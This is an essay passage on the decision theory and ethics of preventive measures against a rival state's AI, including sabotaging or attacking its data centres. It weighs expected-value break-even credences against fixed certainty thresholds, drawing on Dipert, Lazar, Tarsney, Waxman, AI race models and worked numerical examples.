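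The emergency formula lets officials act even when a threat is improbable. At a break-even credence of 0.01, they may act while believing that there is almost certainly no threat. Most courts would not allow the equivalent. In Günther's account, a judge never convicts a defendant who is probably innocent, because a wrongful conviction is always worse than a wrongful acquittal. Acting on a small probability is reasonable when a shipping line buys lifeboats it will probably never use, but it is more troubling when the burden falls on foreigners who never agreed to the precaution.

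### A measure that costs something and may not work

Kaplan counted only the costs of mistakes, and several critics, including the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, objected that correct verdicts may also differ in value. Günther answers that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal both do perfect justice, so neither has a cost. Even if that is right for trials, it is wrong for emergencies, because a state that rightly acts still bears the cost of its measure and may be subjugated anyway, while a state that rightly does not act bears no cost.

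A second formula takes this into account. Let p be the credence in the threat, e the chance that the measure averts it, L the loss if nothing averts it, and C the expected cost of acting. The measure prevents an expected loss of p × e × L, so a state should act when

p × e × L > C,

and the break-even credence is C / (e × L).

In the running example, p is 0.075 and e is 0.40. L is 100 and C is 1, as in the earlier tables. The break-even credence, C/(eL), is 0.025, which is well below 0.075, so the state should act. Acting prevents an expected loss of 3, so after subtracting C the state comes out 2 ahead of doing nothing.

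If the measure never failed, e would be 1 and the break-even credence would fall to 0.01. This is the 99 to 1 case from the earlier table, where the regret was 99 for ignoring a real threat and 1 for acting on a false alarm.

The second formula also shows why a state should not treat a small chance as a certainty. A state certain of the threat could reasonably accept a cost of up to 40 for this measure, but at its actual credence of 0.075 it should accept no more than 3. A credence high enough to justify a low-cost measure does not necessarily justify a costlier one.

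Much depends on what C includes. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, gives the example of firefighters who burn off dry brush to protect a town. If the wind changes, their fire may destroy the town, and he writes that many of Australia's fiercest bushfires began as burns of this kind. An attack on a data centre could likewise cause a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Suppose it adds a 0.03 chance of a catastrophe as bad as subjugation, such as a major war. That adds 0.03 × 100 = 3 to the expected cost, so C rises from 1 to 4 and the break-even credence becomes 0.10. The credence of 0.075 no longer justifies the attack, because the expected cost of attacking is now 1 higher than that of doing nothing.

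In *Just Strike*, a thesis on when military commanders may strike first, Huntsman (2018) thinks Walzer's test for a first strike leaves out the risk of striking, because it covers only whether waiting greatly magnifies the risk. In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba raised the risk to the United States even if Moscow was no more willing to attack than before, because an attack would have involved more missiles and given less warning. An official who considered only that risk would have had a reason to bomb the missile sites. But Huntsman thinks an air strike would probably have led to a global nuclear war, a far worse outcome than living with the missiles.

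Here are the break-even credences for several versions of the example, all with L at 100.

| Case | Expected cost (C) | Chance of averting the threat (e) | Break-even credence | Verdict at 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and infallible measure | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Act |
| Measure that often fails | 1 | 0.40 | 0.025 | Act |
| The same, with a 0.03 chance of catastrophe | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Do not act |
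| Harsh measure compared with a gentler one | 1 more | 0.05 more | 0.20 | Prefer the gentler one |

The last row compares sabotage with the public warning and better defences described earlier. Sabotage can be much better than doing nothing and still be worse than a public warning.

Small changes in the estimates can change the verdict in the third row. If the true credence in the threat is 0.17, which slightly higher figures for each link produced earlier, the dangerous measure is worth taking. It also breaks even at a credence of 0.075 if the chance of catastrophe is 0.02 rather than 0.03, and hardly any analyst could defend one of those figures against the other. Maximin's cut-off for improbable outcomes was also sensitive to small errors, which could make officials ignore a war altogether. Here, a small error in a probability makes little difference to the expected result, because the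 two options have nearly the same expected value near the break-even point.

### Stakes without a limit

The formula makes it tempting to raise L, because a larger loss lowers the credence required. With e at 0.40 and C at 1, a loss of 100 requires a credence of 0.025, while a loss of one million requires only one in 400,000. If the loss has no limit, any credence above zero is enough. Pascal's wager has this structure, since any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite cost. An official who wanted a particular measure could make the same argument by citing permanent tyranny or human extinction, and would need to show only that such an outcome was possible.

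One reply is that enormous stakes usually appear on both sides. Suppose that acting has an ordinary cost of 1 and also a chance q of causing a catastrophe just as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Acting is then worth

(p × e × L) − (q × L) − 1.

In the example of the attack, p × e and q are both 0.03, so the two large terms cancel and acting is worth −1 whether L is 100 or 100 billion. If q were 0.02, a large enough L would justify the attack, but if q were 0.04, a larger L would only count further against it. So once the stakes are high enough, the ordinary costs hardly matter, and officials have to ask whether the measure is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which they can't answer by describing the rival's victory in more frightening terms.

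Another reply is that a larger claim needs its own evidence. "The rival would subjugate everyone for ever" requires more to be true than "the rival would subjugate us". Suppose a subjugation that eventually ended would be a loss of 100, a permanent one would be a loss of 10,000, and officials have a credence of 0.01 that any subjugation would be permanent. The expected loss from subjugation is then 199, so the break-even credence is about half what it would be if the loss were 100. Discounting the larger claim in this way helps against casual exaggeration, but not against someone who raises the loss faster than the credence falls, for instance by replacing 10,000 with a billion and leaving the credence at 0.01.

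Many decision theorists would put an upper limit on L, which blocks the argument but requires somebody to choose the limit. That choice can be partly checked for consistency. A government that sets the loss from subjugation at one million should be prepared to spend on the same scale to prevent other disasters it considers equally bad, including an accident with its own AI. Ignoring very small probabilities would also block the argument, but Lazar rejects such cut-offs because the result depends on how people divide up the outcomes.

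These replies work best for the most dangerous measures, which could clearly cause a catastrophe themselves. Cheap, safe measures don't need them, since buying a satellite on thin evidence does little harm. The objection is hardest to answer for measures between these extremes. Secretly detaining a rival's scientists while they travel abroad, for example, would probably not start a nuclear war, and if L were large enough, the formula would justify it on almost no evidence.

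### Rights as weights on the costs

Someone might object that a scientist's freedom should not be put on the same scale as the price of a satellite. On a *deontological* view of ethics, some acts are wrong even if they would bring about a better result, so people who hold such a view have often been suspicious of expected value. Lazar is a deontologist himself, and he tries to show that deontologists can use most of ordinary decision theory.

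He keeps two parts of that theory. The first, "Ranking", is the claim that people can judge, even if only imprecisely, whether the reasons for or against an act are weightier. The second, "Linear Discounting", is the claim that a reason counts in proportion to the probability that it applies. If an act has a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, the reason against killing that person counts at a tenth of its full strength.

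To defend Ranking, he asks what would follow if two considerations were impossible to compare. He imagines that the only way to save a national park from mining is to set off an explosion that will kill an innocent person. If natural beauty and an innocent life were incomparable, then even a very small chance of the death would be incomparable with saving the park. Nearly every choice carries some small chance of a death, so people could hardly ever choose rationally. The same argument applies to officials who say that nobody can weigh freedom from subjugation against foreign lives. If they were right, they could not justify even a measure with a one in a million chance of killing someone.

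Rights carry special weight in the calculation for the person who would violate them. Each of us, for example, has a stronger reason not to kill than to prevent others from killing. Lazar uses this to explain why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with that patient's organs, and why nobody may break a promise just to stop others from breaking more.

In the formula, this puts a weight on part of C. He gives no weights for cases like this one, but suppose that, for the measure with an expected cost of 1 and no risk of catastrophe, 0.2 of the cost is the state's own expense and 0.8 is harm that it inflicts on people who threaten nobody. If harm that the state inflicts counts four times as much as harm that it fails to prevent, C rises to 0.2 + (4 × 0.8) = 3.4. The break-even credence rises from 0.025 to 0.085, so a credence of 0.075 is no longer enough. Any weight above 3.5 would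 also make 0.075 too low.

Some judgments about simpler cases limit how much more killing can count than letting die. Lazar thinks a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two. If so, for harm of that kind, killing one person cannot count for more than letting five die.

Two more of his trolley cases concern how far a state may favor its own people. If two trolleys are out of control and a father can stop only one, he may save his son rather than ten strangers, but he may not save his son by diverting a trolley towards two strangers. By analogy, a government may put its own citizens first when it decides where to build defences, but it may not count them so heavily when it decides whether to kill foreigners for their sake. Officials considering an armed attack would therefore need a figure for L that doesn't give extra weight to their own side.

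How much each unjustified death counts may also depend on how good the evidence is. Lazar argues that a soldier who kills an innocent person does a greater wrong the more likely it was, when the soldier fired, that the person was innocent. Taking a greater risk of wronging someone shows that person more disrespect. If this is right, weak evidence both lowers the expected benefit of an attack and makes each unjustified death count for more.

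He adds a decision rule called COST. It always permits an agent to choose the option with the highest expected value, and it permits a lesser option if every better one would impose unreasonable costs on the agent. So once a state passes the break-even point, where the costs already include rights, it may act but is not always obliged to. For example, it could decline to send thousands of its own soldiers to their deaths even if sending them would make the world safer on balance.

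None of this fully solves the problem of unlimited stakes, because a large enough L makes a weight of four, or even four thousand, negligible. Some deontologists would go further and refuse to add up small benefits to outweigh a grave harm. In their view, preventing any number of headaches could not justify letting someone die. Officials who agree could not add lost exports and national prestige to L until it outweighed the deaths in an attack. Lazar warns that this idea is very difficult to extend to risky choices. Even a seriously ill patient might survive without treatment, and when death is uncertain, the headaches seem to count again.

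### What more evidence is worth

Besides acting or not acting, officials can often wait and find out more. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, argues that this option to wait explains why urgency matters morally. He sees no reason for a state to hold back just because another country's attack is two years away if it knows, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that the attack will come, that only war can prevent it, and that striking now would save many lives.

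Real officials don't have that certainty, but they usually become less likely to be wrong over time, as new information comes in, some of the old information proves false, and they find mistakes in their own reasoning. A state that acts early gives up some of this chance to correct itself, so the longer before the expected attack it acts, the stronger its evidence must be. Only the harm that waiting would cause counts in favor of acting sooner. Dipert concludes that urgency is not a separate moral condition, but that requiring an "imminent" danger is a wise rule of thumb.

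As with Walzer's "sufficient threat", a danger can be urgent while the harm is still some way off, if the last chance to prevent it comes sooner. Huntsman's example is a leaking ship that will sink in two days. Port is also two days away, so the crew must turn back within the hour, but the captain refuses and they can turn the ship only by killing him.

But a deadline does not make the threat more probable. In another version of Huntsman's story, the deadline is the same but a pump has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the ship afloat. With the illustrative values he assigns to the outcomes, killing the captain has the higher expected value only if the pump is more likely than not to fail. Since its chance of failing is only 20 per cent, the crew should sail on, whereas under maximin they should kill him. Huntsman also imagines a Soviet commander whose satellites report five American missiles,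 a case based on a real false alarm in 1983. She cannot wait for radar to confirm the report, but she does not fire because she thinks a real attack would involve at least fifty missiles.

How much should a state give up to learn more? Suppose officials can order an inquiry that detects a real threat 80 per cent of the time and, when there is no threat, gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Imagine ten thousand governments in their position, each with a well-calibrated credence of 7.5 per cent that the threat is real.

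- The threat is real for 750 of them. The inquiry detects it in 600 cases and misses it in 150.
- For the other 9,250 there is no threat. The inquiry gives a false alarm in 925 cases and correctly finds nothing in 8,325.

After a positive result, the credence in the threat is 600 out of 1,525, or about 0.39, which is above both break-even credences (0.025 and 0.10). After a negative result, it is 150 out of 8,475, or about 0.018, which is below both. The governments should therefore act if the result is positive and hold back if it is negative.

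Acting only on a positive result prevents an expected loss of 0.06 × 0.40 × 100 = 2.4. The state takes the measure in only 15.25 per cent of cases, so if C is 4, the expected cost is 0.61 and inquiring first has a net expected benefit of 1.79. The delay might also give the rival time to move its chips or harden its defences. Suppose this reduces the measure's chance of success from 0.40 to 0.30. The table compares the options, with doing nothing counted as zero.

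| | Act now | Inquire first, no loss from delay | Inquire first, delay cuts e to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4 | −1 | 1.79 | 1.19 |
| C = 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.65 |

When the measure is dangerous, the inquiry turns a bad option into a good one, and it remains worthwhile even if the delay reduces the measure's chance of success to just above 0.10. When the measure would do little harm on a false alarm, the inquiry adds only 0.25, and officials should act at once if waiting would reduce the chance of success below about 0.36. So the more harm a measure would do on a false alarm, the longer it is worth waiting for better evidence, which counts against the claim that there is no time to check before an attack.

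An inquiry has value only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the measure costs 1 and a weaker inquiry detects a real threat 60 per cent of the time, with the same rate of false alarms. A negative result would leave officials' credence in the threat at about 0.035, still above the break-even level of 0.025. They would act whatever the inquiry found, so it would be a waste of time.

With C at 4, even a perfect inquiry, one that always revealed the truth and took no time, would be worth only 2.7. An inquiry that settled only whether the rival would have its system within a year, and nothing about the other links, would be worth 1.8, almost the same as the imperfect inquiry into the whole threat. If it found that the rival would not have the system by then, officials could stop worrying for the year. If it found that the rival would, their credence in the threat would rise to 0.25,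 enough to justify the measure on these figures.

Dipert's claim that people usually become less fallible with time has exceptions. A source can be arrested, and a rival that discovers the inquiry may hide its work or speed it up. But time to think can help even without new facts. According to Huntsman, President Kennedy admitted that without days of secret deliberation in 1962 he might have ordered the air strike.

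### What rivals do in response

The table treats the rival's conduct as fixed, but better information can change how both sides behave. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model of a race to build transformative AI, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team's capability is equally likely to be at any level up to a maximum, and each team chooses once how careful to be. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning but also the chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone. The model compares teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

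Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger of an AI disaster rises as competing teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. For example, suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1 and choose a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that their AI causes no disaster. The team with the higher capability minus safety wins, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, each does best with a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team abandons safety to try to win, and the stronger one keeps only as much safety as its lead in capability allows. That lead is one third on average, so the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

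This model does not show that states should avoid learning about their rivals, because each team in it moves once and cannot call off the race, and nobody is deciding whether to attack. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study the related question of how unequal capabilities, and incomplete information about them, affect competitors' investment in safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) counts their work among models in which uncertainty, information and competition can together encourage risky deployment or too little spending on safety.

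Other models let competitors respond as the race goes on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms watch each other's progress and a firm that stops cannot restart. They examine the roles of monitoring speed and each firm's beliefs about the other's rationality. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* itself assumes that competitors see a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag.

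In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people played a race game of uncertain length, and falling behind led them to develop less safely. Players in a laboratory are not governments, and the risk in the game fell on the individual player, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the result suggests that an inquiry which finds a rival ahead could do harm at home. Suppose every positive result also led the government to rush its own AI, adding a 0.05 chance of a catastrophic accident. With C at 4, that would reduce the inquiry's value of 1.79 by about 0.76. The inquiry would still be worth making, but officials would need a plan for responding to bad news without cutting safety.

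Rivals can adopt the same rule for acting. Dipert ran computer simulations of two players who repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players only retaliated, and others sometimes struck first when the opponent was about to attack. The players who struck first often did better, and under some settings total destruction was also lower. But total destruction rose when much more than 10 per cent of the preventive attacks were mistaken. Dipert cautions that this figure is highly sensitive to the payoffs he chose. Even so, a state acting at the break-even credence of 0.025 would be mistaken about the threat 39 times out of 40, which is far more than 10 per cent. A state that attacks on such evidence encourages others to do the same, and the expected cost of their mistaken attacks should be included in C.

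## Requiring a fixed level of certainty

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius would have rejected a rule that lets a state attack when it is probably wrong about the danger. In his *Laws of War and Peace* (1625), as Dipert reads it, a state may strike first only in rare cases, when it has "moral certainty" that the enemy will attack. Fear of an attack is not enough. Moral certainty is an old term for certainty that is strong enough to act on but short of mathematical proof.

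Later jurists disagreed about whether the standard should depend on the stakes. *Unsatisfying Wars* (Blum and Luban, 2014) quotes two of them. Vattel thought that a state's right to forestall a danger grows "in direct ratio" to the danger's probability and seriousness. This resembles the expected-value formula, in which a danger ten times as serious justifies action at a tenth of the probability. Samuel von Pufendorf allowed preventive war only with a "very good moral certainty" that the other side means harm. His requirement is a *fixed threshold*, a minimum credence that a state must reach before it may take a certain kind of action, and that stays the same from case to case. A state that reaches the threshold must still show that its measure would do more good than harm.

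The main argument for a threshold is that it helps protect the people whom a mistake would hurt. A state that attacks at a very low break-even credence will usually be wrong about the threat, and its only justification to the victims will be that the rare real threat matters more. A threshold also limits what officials can gain by exaggerating the stakes, because a threshold of 0.9 doesn't change however large a loss they claim.

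A fixed threshold is also easier to apply. Blum and Luban argue that a moral principle must be usable by people with little time and incomplete information, and that nobody can really assign a value and a probability to every possible course of action. Officials still have to estimate how probable the threat is, but they don't have to decide how many deaths are as bad as a subjugation.

Vergara (2023), in *Rethinking Preemption And Prevention*, gives certainty an even larger role, distinguishing preemptive from preventive war by how certain the coming violation of rights is rather than how soon it will come. On this view, prevention does not justify a war.

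### Dipert's conditions

Dipert defends some preventive wars, by which he means attacks on a state that has not attacked, but that the attacker reasonably believes will do so at some later time. His account has four conditions of fact:

- The threat to the nation's existence is substantial.
- The enemy will eventually attack.
- The enemy's attack will be unjust.
- Waiting until after the enemy's first strike would seriously increase the risk to the nation or its armed forces.

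Each factual condition on Dipert's list has a matching condition of belief, which requires the government to have strong and objective justification, not just a feeling of certainty, for thinking the fact is true. Dipert assumes for the sake of argument that force would succeed and that no reasonable peaceful option remains, so his list doesn't cover link (d), whether the measure would work.

Dipert separates fact from belief because a government might guess correctly on poor evidence or make a reasonable mistake. In his view, meeting the conditions of belief is enough to make the decision to attack right, but the attack itself is justified only if the facts are as the government believes.

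The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reproduces a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that illustrates a similar distinction. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Surely she should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the others would do more good.

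Dipert gives Iraq in 2003 as an example of a reasonable mistake. He thinks it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, though it turned out to have none. He still doubts that chemical weapons were a grave enough threat to justify the war, and he thinks the evidence for nuclear or biological weapons was almost certainly insufficient.

Dipert thinks people may strike first if their evidence is good enough. He imagines a family whose belligerent neighbour has attacked them before and has sworn to do it again. No police will help. The family learns from a delivery driver that the neighbour has received a mortar, which could kill them all at any moment, and they can stop him only by force that will probably kill him. Many people would agree that the family may strike first, but the neighbour's record and oath leave hardly any doubt about his intentions, and he already has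 the weapon. Officials worried about a rival's unfinished AI cannot be as sure of the rival's intentions, and the rival does not have the weapon yet.

For states, Dipert requires overwhelming evidence of both hostility and military capability, so that the threat is "all but certain". A government must also have looked reasonably hard for evidence against its own case and found nothing substantial. He does not require the "manifest" preparations that Walzer looks for.

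His threshold isn't completely rigid. A graver threat lowers it somewhat, so that a state facing total destruction needs slightly less certainty than one that might lose a city. A longer time before the attack raises it. But it never falls so low that a state may go to war over a threat that is only "somewhat likely". As a rough formula, he makes the justification for war proportional to

P × H × W,

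where P is the probability of the enemy's attack, H the harm it would do and W the danger of waiting, and he adds that each of the three must exceed a minimum. The multiplication lets stakes and probability offset each other, as in Vattel's rule, but only above those minimums. At a credence of 0.075, P would be too low for war, however large H was.

A certainty threshold protects people from false alarms only if officials apply it to the threat as a whole rather than to each belief separately. If officials are 90 per cent sure of each of Dipert's four conditions, and the conditions are independent, they are only about 66 per cent sure that all four hold. If they are 90 per cent sure of each of links (a), (b) and (c) in the AI case, and these are also independent, they are about 73 per cent sure of all three. A minister could then truthfully tell parliament that the government was 90 per cent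 sure of every part of its case, even though there was more than one chance in four that no threat existed.

Dipert adds a *second-order* test of the quality of the evidence. Officials must have good reason to believe that their past judgments from the same kinds of source, such as satellite images, have usually been right. He credits the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent with a similar proposal, that each finding should include the probability that it is mistaken, based on how often such information has been wrong before. Suppose analysts are 95 per cent confident that a rival will finish its system this year, but similar analysts who claimed that much confidence in the past were right only 60 per cent of the time. The government should then use a figure much closer to 60 per cent.

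The test is useful, but "usually right" is a weaker standard than "all but certain". A source that has been right seven times in ten passes the test, but could not by itself make anything all but certain. Some links may also have no record to examine. Analysts may have counted a rival's chips correctly for years, but nobody has a record of judging whether an AI system would be decisive, because no state has ever had a decisive one. On a strict reading of Dipert's test, link (b) fails for that reason alone.

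### Mistaken attacks in a simulated war

Dipert suggests two ways to turn "all but certain" into a number. The simpler one is to take past defensive wars that most people consider justified and examine how reliable the evidence was when the government decided to fight. Before modern communications, a government might learn of a distant invasion from a letter that anyone could have forged, or from a short telegram. If that was good enough evidence of an attack that had already happened, he argues, equally good evidence of a future attack should be enough too. He doesn't calculate a figure this way. The cases also differ in an important way, because an army that marches to meet an invasion will soon discover if there isn't one, while an army that sets out to prevent an attack may never find out whether the enemy would have attacked.

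The other method uses Dipert's computer simulations, mentioned earlier. He based them on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by attacking, although both do worse if both attack than if neither does. The ordinary players copied their opponent's last move, with two exceptions. They started a war at random 1 to 15 per cent of the time, and after attacking they stopped fighting unprompted 5 to 15 per cent of the time. The preventive players behaved similarly, but when the opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, they struck first 10 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the setting. Dipert also made them strike by mistake, at rates from 1 to 20 per cent. He tested dozens of strategies in runs of 500 to 1,000 rounds, repeating the runs up to ten times and averaging the results.

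Because total destruction rose once the rate of mistakes went well above 10 per cent, Dipert speaks of an epistemic threshold of about 90 per cent accuracy. But the 10 per cent figure was highly sensitive to the payoffs and the other probabilities in the strategies. Presumably, the players could tolerate fewer mistakes if a mistaken attack did more damage or if fighting were harder to stop.

An error rate from a game does not by itself establish a moral threshold, even if the game is a good one. Dipert's program had access to the opponent's next move, and he set the rate of mistakes himself, whereas a government has to guess at both. The players could also recover from any single war and play another round, which might not be possible after a war over a decisive AI. And the simulation counted the total destruction on both sides, regardless of whether the victims had threatened anybody. Someone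 who wants a threshold because innocent people have rights will not accept one that changes with the payoffs.

The 10 per cent is also easy to misread. It could be the share of preventive attacks that were mistaken, or how often a player struck an opponent who was not about to attack. These numbers can be very different, so a state could have a 10 per cent false-alarm rate and still be wrong most of the times it attacked. The inquiry described earlier gave a false alarm in only 10 per cent of the cases without a threat, but real threats were so rare that 925 of its 1,525 positive results, about 61 per cent, were false.

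The question behind the simulation is more useful than the number. Dipert proposes that a state considering preventive war should describe its circumstances in general terms, including the strength of its evidence, and ask how much conflict would follow if every state went to war in such circumstances. A government that would be alarmed to see its rival attack on similar evidence has some reason to think its own standard is too low.

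### Objections to drawing a line

Any exact figure for the required certainty looks arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney gives the example of someone who is unsure whether going to a football game would break a promise to a friend. It seems implausible that there is nothing wrong with going if they think there is a 27% chance it would break the promise, but that going is strictly forbidden if they think the chance is 28%.

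The expected-value rule also has a sharp cutoff, but small errors near it do little harm. A fixed threshold can fall where a great deal is at stake. For example, the measure with an expected cost of 4 and a 0.40 chance of success has a net expected benefit of 31.6 at a credence of 0.89 and 32.4 at 0.91, but a threshold of 0.9 forbids it at 0.89 and permits it at 0.91.

Still, people accept somewhat arbitrary lines elsewhere. Citizens don't suddenly become fit to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but a country needs some voting age and should choose it before the election. Likewise, a government could set the required certainty at 0.9 in advance so that officials can't lower it in the middle of a crisis. That would be a reason to adopt 0.9 as a rule, but it wouldn't make killing at 0.89 much worse than killing at 0.91.

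A more technical objection is that a fixed threshold can permit each of two acts but seemingly forbid doing both. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, give an example, which Tarsney retells, of two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He may kill a deliberate murderer but not an innocent person, and he doesn't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. Suppose he may shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is at most 5 per cent, and that chance is 4 per cent for each skier, independently. He may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8 per cent, so apparently he may not shoot both.

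A state that declares emergencies repeatedly is more likely to raise at least one false alarm. If it makes 20 declarations, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) concludes that using a standard like "beyond a reasonable doubt" to decide when killing is permissible faces insurmountable obstacles, and that decision theory is more promising.

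Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups. If the evidence against each skier is strong enough, the marksman may shoot both, and the combined chance of a mistake has no moral importance of its own. They apply the same reasoning to criminal courts. Any system of punishment will foreseeably convict some innocent people, but the courts do not intentionally violate anybody's rights as long as the evidence in each case meets the standard.

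This seems a good answer for the skiers, but it is less helpful to a government choosing a policy, which in effect decides about all 20 declarations at once. A false alarm between nuclear powers could also kill people far from the target, so the 64 per cent chance matters as an expected harm even if it wrongs nobody in particular. The problem is different within a single attack, because the people in a bombed data centre all depend on the same judgment about the rival. If there was no threat, the state has killed all of them for nothing.

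Tarsney replies that the marksman makes two separate choices, and would do so even if he could shoot both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney admits that this leads to a strange result. If the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, he has one choice, and the combined risk is too high for him to shoot. So whether he may fire that bullet depends on whether he could also have shot the skiers one at a time.

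He also thinks anyone who absolutely forbids killing the innocent will face a difficulty of this kind. Suppose a person may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent stranger to save ten others. If a thousand people each take such a risk independently, at least one innocent death is almost certain (a probability of 0.99996). It is hard to see why one person could not take all thousand risks, or even take them at once by pressing one button. A few more small steps lead to killing ten known innocent people to save ten thousand, which an absolutist must forbid. This argument does not threaten people who, like Walzer in his account of supreme emergencies, already think a large enough disaster can justify killing the innocent.

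### Deriving a threshold of 0.5

Tarsney also answers the charge of arbitrariness by deriving a number from a principle called *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so the second dominates. It is hard to think of a reason to choose the first.

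Now suppose that a man may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house, and he has a ticket for a game at the same time. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one as worse than any ordinary loss. If the probability that he promised is 0.5, these are his chances of doing at least as well as each possible result:

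| Result at least as good as | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| An ordinary benefit of 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An ordinary benefit of 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and sometimes more likely, so it dominates and he should paint. If the probability of a promise is 0.49, going to the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has a 0.49 chance. Neither option then dominates, so he may go to the game under the principle.

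The derivation assumes that the man is certain that painting is permissible and knows which option is better for him apart from the promise. If there is a one in three chance that his team will lose and he would hate to watch, he has to paint once the probability of a promise reaches 0.4, rather than 0.5.

Keeping a promise must also count as better than any ordinary benefit. If it counted only as avoiding a wrong, painting could never be worth 20, and it would not dominate however likely the promise was. This assumption is a strong one to apply to war, because it treats a decision not to bomb innocent people as a great positive good. Tarsney reports that someone who is very uncertain about the options' overall value can do without the assumption, but then the acceptable risk is no longer fixed at 0.5. It varies with the stakes and can fall close to zero.

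If the assumptions hold, a state may not attack people who might be innocent unless they are more likely than not to pose a threat. A government might object that it also has a duty to protect its citizens, so it can't be certain that holding back is permissible. But if failing in that duty is as bad as killing innocent people, and fulfilling it is as good as sparing them, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.5.

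Tarsney concedes that a threshold of 0.5 is too lax for the gravest acts. For example, a judge should not feel free to punish a defendant merely because the chance of innocence is 0.49 rather than 0.51. Tarsney presents 0.5 as a minimum that other arguments could raise, but he doubts that a deontologist can easily make the threshold stricter for graver wrongs without moving towards expected value reasoning.

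### Standards of proof

Courts have long required stronger evidence when the consequences are more serious. American courts decide most civil disputes on the preponderance of the evidence, and criminal cases on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is often put at a probability of 0.9 or higher. Between the two is a third standard, "clear and convincing evidence". In 1979 the US Supreme Court required it before a state could confine someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, and doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was likely to be dangerous. That case is closer to an AI emergency than a murder trial is, because it concerns what someone may do in the future.

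The law of self-defence sets no numerical standard of certainty. According to *Self Defense Without Imminence* (2019), people may use force if they reasonably believe it necessary to protect themselves against an imminent and unlawful attack. The article argues for dropping "imminent". Without it, the law would have to rely more on "reasonably" to limit the use of force, since a belief about an attack next year usually has less evidence behind it than a belief about a raised knife.

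Waxman (2009), in *Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction*, proposes a test of reasonableness that falls between two schools. The traditional school holds that a state needs UN Security Council approval to use force unless it faces an imminent and specific threat, while the "unilateralist" school holds that states keep a broader right to strike first. Waxman would make a narrow exception to the need for approval when force is reasonably necessary, judged by objective standards, so a leader's sincere conviction would not be enough.

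Waxman's test suits a world in which certainty is rare. He expects that in the hardest cases, the intelligence will be open to reasonable debate and impossible to settle with high certainty. If so, requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt would in practice forbid force in those cases. Dipert is more hopeful, and argues that modern surveillance may sometimes give a state better evidence of a future attack than earlier governments had of an attack that had already happened. That may be true of tanks and missile sites, which satellites can photograph, but it is much less clear for the intentions of a government that has not yet built its weapon.

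But "reasonable" leaves partly open how much evidence is enough. Waxman asks what level of certainty is reasonable, and says that rules of evidence reflect policy choices about how to balance risks. Two governments could apply his test honestly and still disagree, because one was more afraid of missing a threat and the other was more afraid of starting a needless war.

### Risks that a state already accepts

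Blum and Luban offer a test for whether a government is asking for too little evidence. They mainly discuss when a state must stop fighting, and they reject the idea that it may continue until its own risk is close to zero. Military action often moves risk from the state's citizens to foreigners, many of whom are innocent. Once the risk to its citizens is low enough for a decent life, a state may not reduce it further by exposing innocent foreigners to a higher risk than that.

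From this they conclude that a state should not treat a security risk as vastly more important than a risk of similar size from another source, a rule of thumb they call Minimum Consistency Toward Risks. They compare about 15,000 murders a year in the United States with an average of about 65 deaths a year from terrorism, or 140 if the September 11 attacks are included. American governments set out to reduce crime, but President George W. Bush promised in 2001 to continue the war on terror until every terrorist group of global reach had been "found, stopped and defeated".

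Blum and Luban present the rule as a useful warning sign rather than a moral requirement, and they accept that fearing an enemy more than a disease can be rational. They worry that war prevention looks more attractive than it should because a state can shift the burden onto foreigners, which it cannot do when preventing an earthquake.

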